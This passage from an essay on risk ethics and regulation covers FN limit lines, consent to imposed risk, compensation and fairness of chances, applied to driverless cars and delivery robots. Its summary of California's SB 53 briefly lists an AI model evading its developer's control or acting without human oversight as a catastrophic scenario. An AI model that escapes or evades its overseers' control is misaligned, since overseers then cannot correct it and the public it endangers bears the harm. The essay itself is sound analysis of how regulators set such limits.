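| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 |

The Dutch limit allowed only 4 accidents with 50 deaths in 10 million years. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a paper for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, found that national limits differed by a factor of more than 100 and questioned the merit of one as strict as the Dutch limit. In practice, though, Dutch authorities could approve a site above the limit if they gave reasons, and they had to justify the risk even for a site below it.

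Under a new planning act, the Netherlands has since replaced its numerical test of group risk with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, but kept its numerical test of individual risk at a location. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a briefing from the Dutch public safety institute, describes the change, and Post (2023), in *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*, dates it to 1 January 2024.

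### How steep the line should be

The choice of α determines how much worse policy D is than policy A. On the British line they are equally bad, because A has ten times the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death and D has ten times the permitted frequency of accidents with 100. On the Dutch line A exceeds the limit a hundredfold and D ten-thousandfold. HSE's original point covers only accidents with 50 or more deaths, so it excludes D but does not apply to A.

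TU Delft explains α = 2 by the public's aversion to large accidents, but the evidence for that aversion is weak. O'Donnell describes a 2008 literature review for HSE that found little sign that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People react more strongly to accidents they dread, accidents that reveal something about future dangers, and accidents for which a business or government may be to blame. A 2009 study found some qualitative support for an aversion to scale in decisions as a whole, but the balance of opinion was against including it in numerical estimates of risk. These findings concern what people feel and do not settle whether a regulator ought to prefer many small accidents to one large one.

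If the reviews are right, the number of deaths is a poor predictor of public reaction. One death caused by a fault that every driverless car shares could alarm people more than a coach crash that kills 30, because they would learn more from it about what might happen next.

Companies sometimes have other reasons for a steep line. Lewis gives the example of a firm that believes its survival would be in danger if it killed 10 or more people more than once in 10 years, or 100 or more people more than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has an α of about 1.5. It reflects how shareholders, regulators and the press would treat the firm, so there is no particular reason to think it also protects the people who might die appropriately.

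A steep line can also come from a limit on the spread of outcomes. TU Delft describes a national criterion proposed by Dutch advisers on flood defences:

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, σ(N) is the standard deviation, and k is 3. The factor β makes the limit lower for risks that people have not chosen. If a site has a yearly accident probability p, and an accident always kills N people, then

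σ(N) = N√(p(1 − p))

which is close to N√p when p is small. With M independent sites, the standard deviation of the national total is √M times as large. For rare, large accidents it far outweighs the expected deaths, so the criterion is roughly k·√M·N·√p ≤ 100β. Squaring both sides gives

p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β/(k√M))²

α = 2 follows from penalising the standard deviation. C depends on how many sites share the national allowance. With 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the formula gives the Dutch value of C, 0.001. A designer who applied the formula to driverless cars would have to decide whether to count each car or the whole fleet as a site, and the limit would depend heavily on that choice.

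TU Delft's page contains an error that would defeat the purpose of the criterion. It gives the standard deviation as √(p(1 − p)N), which is correct when N people die independently of one another. For a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100, that formula gives 0.0995 and 0.1000, so the two systems look almost the same. The correct figures are 0.0995 and 1.0. Policies C and D in the example of the hundred people differ in the same way, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 3.16 deaths.

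### Using both limits for dikes

TU Delft combines individual and societal limits in an example about dike rings, which are flood-prone areas that dikes and high ground protect. The Netherlands has about 100 of them. Suppose that a flood would kill a resident with probability 0.1. If nobody's yearly risk may exceed 1 in 100,000, the yearly probability of a flood can be at most

0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001

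or 1 in 10,000. This limit is the same whether the area has ten residents or a million.

For the societal limit, β is 0.1 and M is 100, so C is (10/30)², or 0.11. (TU Delft prints 1,000 instead of 100 in the numerator, but its answer of 0.11 is right for 100.) The limit on the probability of a flood that kills N people is 0.11/N². This equals the individual limit at about 33 deaths and is stricter for floods that would kill more. For a flood that would kill 1,000, the societal limit is about 1 in 9 million, some 900 times stricter than the individual one. TU Delft adds a third limit, based on the cost of dikes and flood damage, and suggests building to whichever of the three is strictest.

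A resident of a small area where a flood would kill ten people may face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, while a resident of the area where it would kill 1,000 faces about 1 in 90 million. The individual limit guarantees both residents a minimum level of protection, but the societal limit, oddly, gives much more to the one with more neighbours.

### Using both limits for rocket launches

The United States applies both kinds of limit to commercial space launches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, in force in August 2026, an operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 0.0001 and no member of the public has more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits for people who work for neighbouring operations are looser, at 0.0002 expected casualties and a 1 in 100,000 chance for each person. The collective total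 excludes people in aircraft, whom the rule protects separately. The same limits apply again to re-entry.

Each limit rules out something the other allows. The collective limit stops an operator from exposing a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each, which would mean one expected casualty per launch. The individual limit stops the operator from placing the whole collective allowance on one person, whose risk would then be 1 in 10,000. Dividing every risk in the four policies by a thousand makes each policy's expected deaths equal to the collective limit. The named person under A then faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the individual limit, so A fails. B, C and D pass because everyone's risk is 1 in a million.

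The rule deals with accidents like D through a separate requirement on high-consequence events. An operator can meet it by showing that no reasonably foreseeable kind of failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average once it had happened. The operator can also meet it by using a system for aborting the flight, or by satisfying the Federal Aviation Administration that the vehicle is reliable enough. Unlike the collective limit, the 0.001 threshold limits the severity of a failure separately from its probability, but it is still an average. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one person and a failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a hundred both average 0.001 casualties, whereas an FN line with α = 2 would treat the second as much worse.

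The protection a limit gives also depends on how regulators divide up the risk. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the individual limit of 1 in a million applied to each hazard separately, so debris, toxic gas and blast could each reach the full limit. The current rule applies the limit to the three combined, but it still covers only one launch at a time and sets no yearly cap. Someone living beside a site with 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit, would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

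Lewis wrote in 2007 that limits on expected deaths were extremely rare, or unknown, among organisations in his field. He thought they had little benefit because they do not show the size of accidents and are hard to compare across facilities. The launch rule partly avoids his objection by adding the other two requirements.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) made the best-known criticism of limit lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*. They argue that the lines produce inconsistent judgements and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A site passes only if its FN curve is below the line everywhere, so the verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most.

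Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that a limit of this kind can treat two sites as equally tolerable even when one is expected to kill many more people. Under the line F(N) ≤ 0.01/N, a site whose only possible accident kills one person, once in a hundred years, is exactly at the limit, with 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site that follows the line from 1 death to 1,000 is also exactly at the limit, but its expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year, which is 7.5 times as many.

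The more serious criticism is that these limits are inconsistent. Two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together, and two intolerable systems should be intolerable together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example that breaks this rule. Each system's limit is F(N) ≤ 1/N, where F(N) is the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. One system kills 10 people once in ten years and the other kills 100 people once in a hundred years, so each is exactly at its limit. The limit for the two together is 2/N. They have 0.11 accidents per year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 with 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. The combined system therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit.

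The problem is clearer if both accidents become one and a half times as frequent. Each system then fails on its own, but together they pass, with frequencies of 0.165 and 0.015 against limits of 0.2 and 0.02, even though merging them makes nobody safer. They pass because each system had used up its allowance at only one size of accident, and the other system's unused allowance at that size now covers the excess.

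A regulator could refuse to double the limit when two systems merge. The original pair would then fail, because 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1, and operators would have a reason to split one system into two. Whether or not the limit doubles, whether systems pass depends partly on what counts as one system, which doesn't affect how many people die.

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility instead. The regulator assigns a badness u(N) to an accident with N deaths, multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results. This sum does not depend on how accidents are grouped into systems. If u(N) is just N, the rule minimises expected deaths, and all four policies score the same. If u(N) is N², A scores 0.1 and D scores 10. A regulator can therefore still be averse to large accidents, but must specify how averse when it chooses u(N).

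Høj points out that a line with a given α corresponds to u(N) proportional to N^α, and works out what this means if preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. With α = 2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 700 million francs, and the whole accident as 70 billion. With α = 3, an accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7,000 trillion francs, while yearly world output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends modelling the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly, which would at least make such figures easy to challenge.

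Defenders of FN limits mostly reply that the limits are useful in practice. HSE concedes that the method has drawbacks but has found it helpful "in the absence of much else", if used sensibly. Lewis notes that a curve is hard to judge when it exceeds the line in one place and is well below it elsewhere, which is close to Evans and Verlander's first complaint. He still thinks the lines help when people use them in context, because they show how frequency varies with accident size and, if steep, favour designs with less potential for disaster. O'Donnell compares measures and finds no significant disadvantages in FN curves. O'Donnell mentions the concern about disutility and refers to a 1998 note by I. L. Hirst for an answer, but does not give Hirst's argument.

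These replies support the curve better than the line. Evans and Verlander could accept everything Lewis says about seeing frequency and size together, since a regulator needs the same information to calculate expected disutility. The better defence of the line is that it sets a ceiling, whereas expected disutility can allow any accident if the benefits are large enough. HSE makes the same complaint about utility-based criteria in general. HSE also notes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing different kinds of death, so a regulator may find it easier to get agreement on one limit than on a whole function u(N).

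How much the inconsistency matters depends on what else constrains the decision. In Britain the ALARP duty still applies below the line, and an inspector can see when an operator has redrawn a boundary to pass. An agent constrained only by the line could use the whole allowance, like Høj's second site, so its objective would also need to include expected harm. Neither rule would help the named person under policy A, since u(N) depends on how many people die in an accident, and A and B are still equal.

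### Casualty thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers have begun to use similar thresholds for advanced AI. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

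- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the number at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final figure is almost the same as HSE's 50, but the Act's findings do not explain the choice. HSE also specifies how often an accident of that size may happen, whereas SB 53 gives only the size. The Act leaves the acceptable probability to large developers, who must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

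The definition counts casualties regardless of who they are. Fifty-one users who accepted the risk count the same as fifty-one passers-by who did not, and it doesn't matter whether the same group was in danger all along. The harm must also come from a single incident, so the definition excludes a large total that builds up slowly. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents would resemble TU Delft's 10 million cars, and none of those incidents would reach the threshold.

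The definition also does not cover every large accident. A software fault that made a fleet of driverless cars kill 100 people would exceed its threshold, but the cars' software might not be a frontier model, and an accidental fault would probably not fit any of the three categories.

Another part of SB 53 gives individuals some protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including any loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures even one person. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, the risk assessments that developers must make beforehand cover only harm on a much larger scale.

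SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says SB 53 mirrors a bill that New York's legislature had sent to the governor. That bill, the RAISE Act, has since become law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026.

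## Consent and voluntary exposure

Britain's upper limit on individual risk is ten times higher for workers than for members of the public. The natural explanation is that workers agreed to their risk and the public did not. Agreeing to a risk can mean at least four things, any of which can be true without the others: choosing it, knowing about it, benefiting from it or being able to avoid it. HSE similarly says that people judge man-made hazards partly by how well they understand the process, how fairly the danger is spread, how much control they have over their exposure, and whether they took the risk on voluntarily.

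### Choosing, knowing, benefiting and avoiding

| | Chose the risk? | Knows about it? | Benefits from it? | Can avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | Yes | Usually in detail | Yes | Yes, by giving up climbing |
| Factory worker | Partly, by taking the job | As far as the employer explains it | Yes, through wages | Only by changing jobs |
| Neighbour of the factory | Seldom | Often not | Perhaps, through local jobs | Only by moving house |
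| Passenger in an automated car | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes, by travelling another way |
| Pedestrian beside the car | No | Hardly | Only if the cars improve the town | Hardly, except by staying indoors |

Only the climber has a clear yes in every column. She can also lower her risk by climbing well or turning back. The passenger can refuse the ride but has almost no control once it starts.

How freely a worker accepts a job's risks depends on what other jobs are available. The evidence that wages compensate workers for danger is mixed. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reports that larger American coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones in 1967, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. The industrial wage-setting manuals consulted for the paper attributed at most 10% of pay to a job's hazards.

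Neighbours of the same factory can also differ in how voluntary their exposure is. One family may have bought a cheap house knowing the factory was there, while the family next door moved in years before it was built. Both families face the same individual risk, and neither family's children chose their exposure.

These differences matter because the four facts support different moral claims. Choice gives permission only if the person knows roughly what they are choosing, and the permission is weaker when every alternative is terrible. Benefit affects whether an arrangement is fair, but it isn't permission. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if she recovers. Regulators usually think of an imposed risk as one that the exposed person did not choose and cannot easily avoid. The pedestrian's risk is clearly imposed in this sense, while the passenger's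 is not.

### Starr's thousandfold ratio

The best-known attempt to measure how much voluntariness matters is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969). Starr assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between benefit and risk by trial and error, in which case accident records should show which risks people accept. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

For each activity, Starr estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing and another for involuntary ones. At the same level of benefit, the voluntary curve was about three orders of magnitude higher, so he suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. On both curves, risk R appeared to rise with about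 the cube of benefit B:

R ∝ B³

Otway and Cohen tried to reproduce these results from Starr's own data. His involuntary curve had four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not estimated a benefit for natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without that point, the best fit had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for the voluntary activities.

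With these powers the two curves cross, and the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant. It is proportional to B^(1.8 − 6), or B^(−4.2), so doubling the benefit B divides the ratio by about 18. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio drawn from the data speculative. They also had little trust in their own curves, since moving one point could change them greatly.

The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 from the output of the utility industries. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk. If Starr had overstated the benefit of every involuntary activity tenfold, correcting the error would eliminate the gap between his two curves.

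A larger problem is that accident records cannot show whether anyone consented. People may live with a high risk because they judge it worthwhile, because they don't know about it, or because nobody with power listens to them. The records look the same in all three cases. Otway and Cohen make part of this point, noting that the statistics record actual risks, while people decide based on what they perceive and the information they have.

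### Fischhoff's questionnaires

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the original study and a repeat of it. The original participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some estimated each item's benefit to society and others its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer or riskier the activity could be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable level. In the repeat, those who had judged risks gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable score was 6.3.

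The answers cast doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. In half of the judgements in 1978, the participant thought the activity should be safer. Acceptable risk increased with benefit, but only moderately, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups.

Participants also rated each activity on nine scales, including how voluntary it was, how much control people had and how much they dreaded it. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread but only 0.08 with involuntariness. This suggests that people do not see a risk as larger merely because somebody imposes it. They may still accept less of an imposed risk, because a person can judge two risks to be equal and object more to the one they did not choose.

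Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Involuntariness was more clearly linked to perceived risk than in 1978, but it was hard to separate from the other characteristics participants rated. People usually rated more voluntary activities as more controllable too, with a correlation of 0.80. An analysis that grouped the nine scales by how they varied together placed involuntariness partly with dread, unlike in 1978.

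When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales together to predict perceived risk, each point towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added 10.2 to the risk score, and dread no longer had a significant effect. An increase of 10.2 is substantial, since average scores ran from 17 to 77. But in the same model, more controllable activities seemed riskier, the reverse of what one would expect if control reassures people. With 30 activities and nine overlapping scales, the estimates of each scale's separate effect are probably not very reliable.

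Less voluntary activities were also rated as more beneficial, with each point towards "involuntary" going with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest this may be because society is more willing to impose a risky technology when it is very useful. Electric power, for example, scored high on benefit and was among the less voluntary activities. The studies therefore give good reason to think that dread, control and benefit explain some of what Starr attributed to voluntariness, but they don't show how much.

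Commercial aviation shows why it helps to distinguish choice from control. Starr placed it on his involuntary curve. The 2013 participants rated it 2.88 for voluntariness, where 1 is fully voluntary and 7 fully involuntary, but only 2.68 for control, where 1 is uncontrollable. They evidently thought passengers choose to fly but can do little to protect themselves once aboard. Passengers in automated cars are in much the same position.

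### The Dutch policy factor

Dutch engineers have turned voluntariness into a number. According to TU Delft, the flood-defence advisers who put the factor β into their societal limit, to make it lower for risks that people have not chosen, also used it in a limit on individual risk:

IR < β × 1 in 10,000 per year

The baseline, where β is 1, is the yearly risk of death in traffic for young men, the group in most danger on the road.

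| Activity | β | Limit per year | Voluntariness | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountaineering | 100 | 1 in 100 | Voluntary | Direct |
| Motorcycling | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Voluntary | Direct |
| Driving a car | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Neutral | Direct |
| Living with a flood risk | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Involuntary | Some |
| Living near a factory | 0.01 | 1 in a million | Involuntary | None |

The values of β vary by a factor of 10,000 from top to bottom, and voluntariness can't account for all of it. Floods and factories are both involuntary, but their values differ tenfold, and they also differ in benefit. Mountaineering and motorcycling have the same labels in both columns, yet their values also differ tenfold. The advisers probably fitted β to accident statistics, assuming, as Starr did, that these reflect what society accepts. The figure for mountaineering describes how dangerous climbing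 is, so it is odd to call it a limit that a climber with a risk of 1 in 50 would exceed.

β is harder to apply to an automated car because one crash can threaten several people with different β values. Suppose a designer sets β at 1 for the passenger and 0.01 for a pedestrian, and a crash has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and a 50% chance of killing the pedestrian. Dividing each person's limit by their probability of death gives the highest permitted yearly probability of a crash involving that person, which is 1 in 100 for the passenger and 1 in 500,000 for the pedestrian. If the designer decides that the pedestrian gets "some" benefit from the cars, as a resident does from living in a prosperous delta, β rises to 0.1 and the permitted probability for the pedestrian rises tenfold, to 1 in 50,000.

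The tenfold British gap is modest by comparison and disappears at the broadly acceptable level. HSE explains that people are far less tolerant of risks imposed on them that they can do little to control, unless they consider those risks negligible. It also notes that regulators often control even voluntary activities, such as bungee jumping, to keep people from taking needless risks.

### The argument from consent

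Starr's data and the questionnaires are about what risks people accept. Whether anyone may expose a person to a risk without asking is a moral question, and a simple argument suggests that no one may.

1. Exposing people to a risk of serious harm without their consent wrongs them.
2. Whoever operates an autonomous agent in public exposes third parties to such a risk, and they have not consented.
3. It is never permissible to wrong people.
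4. So it is wrong to operate the agent in public.

Premise 1 explains a distinction that most people draw but some moral theories miss. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same advantage. Yet a climber who accepts a 1 in 100 chance of death to see a view wrongs nobody. If she got the same view by putting a sleeping stranger at the same risk, she would seem to wrong him even if he woke up unharmed.

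Premise 2 is true of the pedestrian but not of the passenger. People often leave out premise 3, which seems obvious but can be questioned. An ambulance driver who speeds to a hospital endangers people who never agreed to the risk. We might say that the driver has a sufficient excuse, or that the act was right although those people have a complaint.

The main objection is to premise 1. In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) begin by observing that virtually all activity imposes some risk on others. A right against all such risk would forbid nearly everything, which they call the problem of paralysis. Driving to work, lighting a stove or keeping a dog would need the agreement of everyone nearby, and any one of them could refuse.

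Even if almost everyone were willing to consent, unanimity would be rare. If each person independently has a 99% chance of saying yes, 100 people will all agree about 37% of the time, and 1,000 people about once in 23,000 times. Anyone with a veto could also hold out for payment. Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out a careful automated car along with a reckless one, since the pedestrian has consented to neither, so it gives no reason to replace a dangerous car with a safer one.

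Abandoning the right altogether is unattractive because the obvious alternative, allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs, could permit policy A, which puts a 10% risk of death on one named person so that others save time. Philosophers have therefore looked for a weaker right. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that the rights of those who impose risks count as well as the rights of those exposed to them, because a ban on all risk would leave nobody free to act. With a driverless car, the passenger and the operator impose the risk, so the strength of the case for a journey depends on its purpose, such as reaching a hospital or fetching a sandwich.

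### Thresholds and implied agreement

One way to weaken the right is to say that only risks above some threshold violate it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked "how slight a probability of a harm" would violate somebody's rights. He considered a cutoff that falls as the harm becomes more severe, so that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise might be permissible and the same chance of death might not, but he found no principled place to set it. HSE's figure of 1 in a million would work as a threshold in practice, though it is based on comparisons with everyday risks and not on a theory of rights.

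Small risks also add up. A thousand operators could each stay within a threshold of 1 in a million a year and still expose one resident to a total annual risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the threshold applied to her total risk instead, whether a new delivery robot was allowed to pass her door would depend on what every other operator was doing. The robot would need data on the risk she already bears from traffic, work and everything else. Its cameras could not provide this, and a database that did would intrude on her privacy, again without her consent.

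Holm (2016) argues in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless someone can adequately explain where the risk threshold lies. That seems correct if the right is supposed to be precise. But many useful rights have vague boundaries, and the vagueness does little to excuse imposing a 10% risk of death.

Another reply is that people have consented without saying so. Actual consent is an agreement a person has in fact given, as when a passenger books a ride after reading about its dangers. Tacit consent is also real, but people give it through their conduct, as when someone accepts the rules of poker by sitting down at the table. It counts only if the person knows what their conduct will mean to others and has a reasonable way to refuse.

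Stepping onto a pavement is poor evidence of consent to a trial of automated cars, because a pedestrian has to go out to buy food. David Hume made the same kind of objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. To establish tacit consent, an agent would need evidence that the pedestrian had heard of the trial and had another practical route. Designers could occasionally get that evidence. If a company tests its cars on only one of two equally convenient roads and puts up signs there, people who take that road have arguably accepted some of the risk.

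Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give if asked and properly informed of the risk, regardless of what they have done. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, because they cannot ask and can be fairly sure what the patient would want. An agent passing a stranger can't ask either, but it has much less evidence of what the stranger would want. A parent with a small child, a keen user of driverless taxis and someone who distrusts the whole industry might all answer differently, so the agent would need information about their values as well as their circumstances.

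The designer could instead ask what a reasonable person would accept. That is easier to answer, but it is a different question from whether someone consented. The stranger who would have refused has still not consented, and the designer can say only that she should have.

### Compensation

Holm also examines the proposal that a right against risk is not absolute, and that whoever infringes it must compensate the victim. This would end the veto, because an operator could go ahead and pay afterwards. The operator might owe payment for the risk itself or only for any harm that follows.

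Paying people for the risk itself soon becomes impractical. At HSE's 2008 value of about £1.65 million for a prevented death, a 1 in a billion chance of killing a pedestrian is worth about a sixth of a penny, far less than the operator would spend on identifying the pedestrian. The HSE value is also an average for public decisions, and there is no reason to think that each pedestrian would accept a payment based on it. Compensating people properly would require knowing who they were, what risk the agent had imposed on them and how much they minded.

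Paying only for harm requires much less information, since the operator needs to identify only the people the agent injures. Ordinary liability law works roughly this way. This approach suits a broken arm or a dented bicycle but works badly for a death, because the money goes to someone other than the person who died. A rule that permits any risk as long as the operator can pay would also favour rich operators.

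Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* adds a condition for harms that money cannot make up for but that somebody could still repair. She argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of more such harm than anyone could realistically repair, partly because people who make decisions about risk are uncertain about the morality of their actions as well as the facts. The condition suits autonomous agents in one respect, because an operator can assess its own capacity to repair damage without knowing anything about particular strangers. But no operator can repair a death, so on a strict reading the condition would again paralyse any agent heavy enough to kill.

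### Hansson's exchange of risks

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, begins with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something stronger overrides it. On his account, the right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that leaves the exposed person better off.

In the simplest case, two people exchange risks. Ann's driving endangers Bob and Bob's driving endangers Ann, but each would rather accept the other's risk than give up driving. Neither needs the other's permission for each journey, so neither can veto the other's journeys. The risks need not be of the same kind. A farmer whose tractor endangers motorists may benefit from a chemical plant whose lorries endanger him.

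This test looks at each exposed person rather than at total gains and losses. The factory's neighbours must themselves gain from the system, even if its customers gain more than the neighbours lose. The fairness requirement also rules out arrangements in which everyone gains a little but one group bears nearly all the danger. Hansson therefore gives benefit much of the role that consent had in the original argument. Somebody who gains from a fair system cannot veto it, even if she hates it and would leave if she could.

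For a pedestrian who never uses automated cars, the result of the test depends on what the designer compares those cars with. If her yearly risk from human drivers is 1 in 50,000 and automated cars would halve it, she gains from the switch. Compared with a town without cars, she is worse off with either kind. Defenders of automated driving choose the comparison with human drivers, which is fair where automated cars replace human-driven ones but not where they add to the traffic.

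It also matters which activities count as part of the system. Almost everyone benefits from modern industry as a whole, so if all of it counts, an operator could defend nearly any particular risk by pointing to vaccines and electric light. Hansson's principle would then let a factory owner refuse to install a cheap safety valve because the neighbours have had good lives overall. The test is more demanding if the benefits have to come from the activity that causes the risk, or at least from activities that could not go on without similar risks.

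To apply the principle person by person, an agent would need to know whether each stranger uses similar services, what risks they impose on others and whether they gain on balance, none of which it can tell by looking at someone on a kerb. But a designer or a city could compare where the cars drive with where their users live before deployment. Averages would not be enough, because some districts may fare worse than the average, just as tenants with bad landlords faced a higher risk from gas than the national figure. If the cars take short cuts through a district where few people can afford them, the residents carry a risk for others and get little in return. The designer could then change the routes, lower the speeds there or offer the residents cheaper rides.

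Of the four policies for a hundred people, A fails Hansson's test unless the named person gets something extraordinary in return. B and D can each pass if all hundred people share the benefits.

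## Equal chances, equal outcomes and the danger of many deaths

Hansson's test depends on whether a system of risk-taking is fair. Fairness can apply to people's chances before the outcome is known (ex ante) or to what they end up with (ex post). Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate the two for decisions that may cause deaths, and treat ex ante equity as a matter of the process that leads to the deaths.

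In the hundred-person example, policy A is unfair in both chances and outcomes. B gives everyone an equal chance, but its outcomes are as unequal as A's. C also gives equal chances, and when anyone dies under it, usually only one person does. D is the only policy that is fair in both senses, because all hundred people always live or die together.

This may count in D's favour, because people sometimes want to share a fate. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they split up, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, they all survive with probability 3/4 and all die with probability 1/4. Each person has a 1/4 chance of dying either way, but flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement,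 so Schelling thought they should do it. By contrast, the American President and Vice President travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to rule out caring about chances. Suppose a planner ranks policies by the expected value of some measure of social good. Suppose also that the planner prefers any policy that gives everyone a higher expected utility, where a person's utility measures how well things go for them. Economists call this second condition the ex ante Pareto principle. Harsanyi showed that the planner must then rank policies by a sum of individual utilities, possibly weighted.

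Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967. Fleurbaey (2009) sets out Diamond's example in *Assessing risky social situations*. A planner has a prize worth 4 units of utility to either Ann or Bob, and can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin for it. Total utility is 4 either way, so a planner who adds up utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Policies A and B pose the same problem, with a risk of death in place of a prize.

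The usual reply is that the advantage of the toss vanishes once the coin has landed. If Ann wins, she has the prize and Bob has nothing, just as if the planner had chosen her. If Bob wins, their positions are reversed, which makes no difference to an impartial planner. So the toss is certain to produce a result no better than the one Diamond thought inferior. Critics also asked why a planner who values equal chances should stop at one toss. After Ann has won, her chance is 1 and Bob's is 0, and another toss would make them equal again. Epstein and Segal answered in 1992 that the planner's decision can depend on the past, so Bob is not owed another toss because he has already had his chance.

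This answer matters for an agent that replans many times a minute. Suppose a delivery robot draws lots to decide which street will bear the risk of its journey, then recalculates everyone's chances at the first corner. The chances are now unequal, so the robot has the same reason to draw lots again. To avoid this, the designer has to include the earlier draw in the information the robot uses to make decisions.

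The philosopher John Broome proposed another solution in 1984: treat fairness as part of the outcome. Losing after a fair toss is then a different outcome for Bob from losing without one. If being passed over without a chance lowers Bob's utility by 1 unit, the total is 3 when the planner names Ann and 4 when the planner tosses the coin. A planner who maximises total utility will now toss the coin, and Harsanyi's theorem still holds.

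Broome's proposal is plausible, since people resent never having had a chance. But its conclusion depends entirely on the size of the harm to Bob, and a planner could defend almost any preference by adding a suitable item to the description of the outcome. Fleurbaey would prefer a theory with explicit fairness requirements. He leaves that for future research and assumes for now that the utilities already reflect everything relevant, including the fairness of any lottery.

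### Keeney's conflict between equality and catastrophe aversion

Equal chances can also conflict with the wish to avoid accidents that kill many people. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that if a planner prefers equal risks and judges policies by a utility function over the number of deaths, that function must be risk-prone, meaning the planner would rather gamble on the number of deaths than accept a known number equal to the gamble's average.

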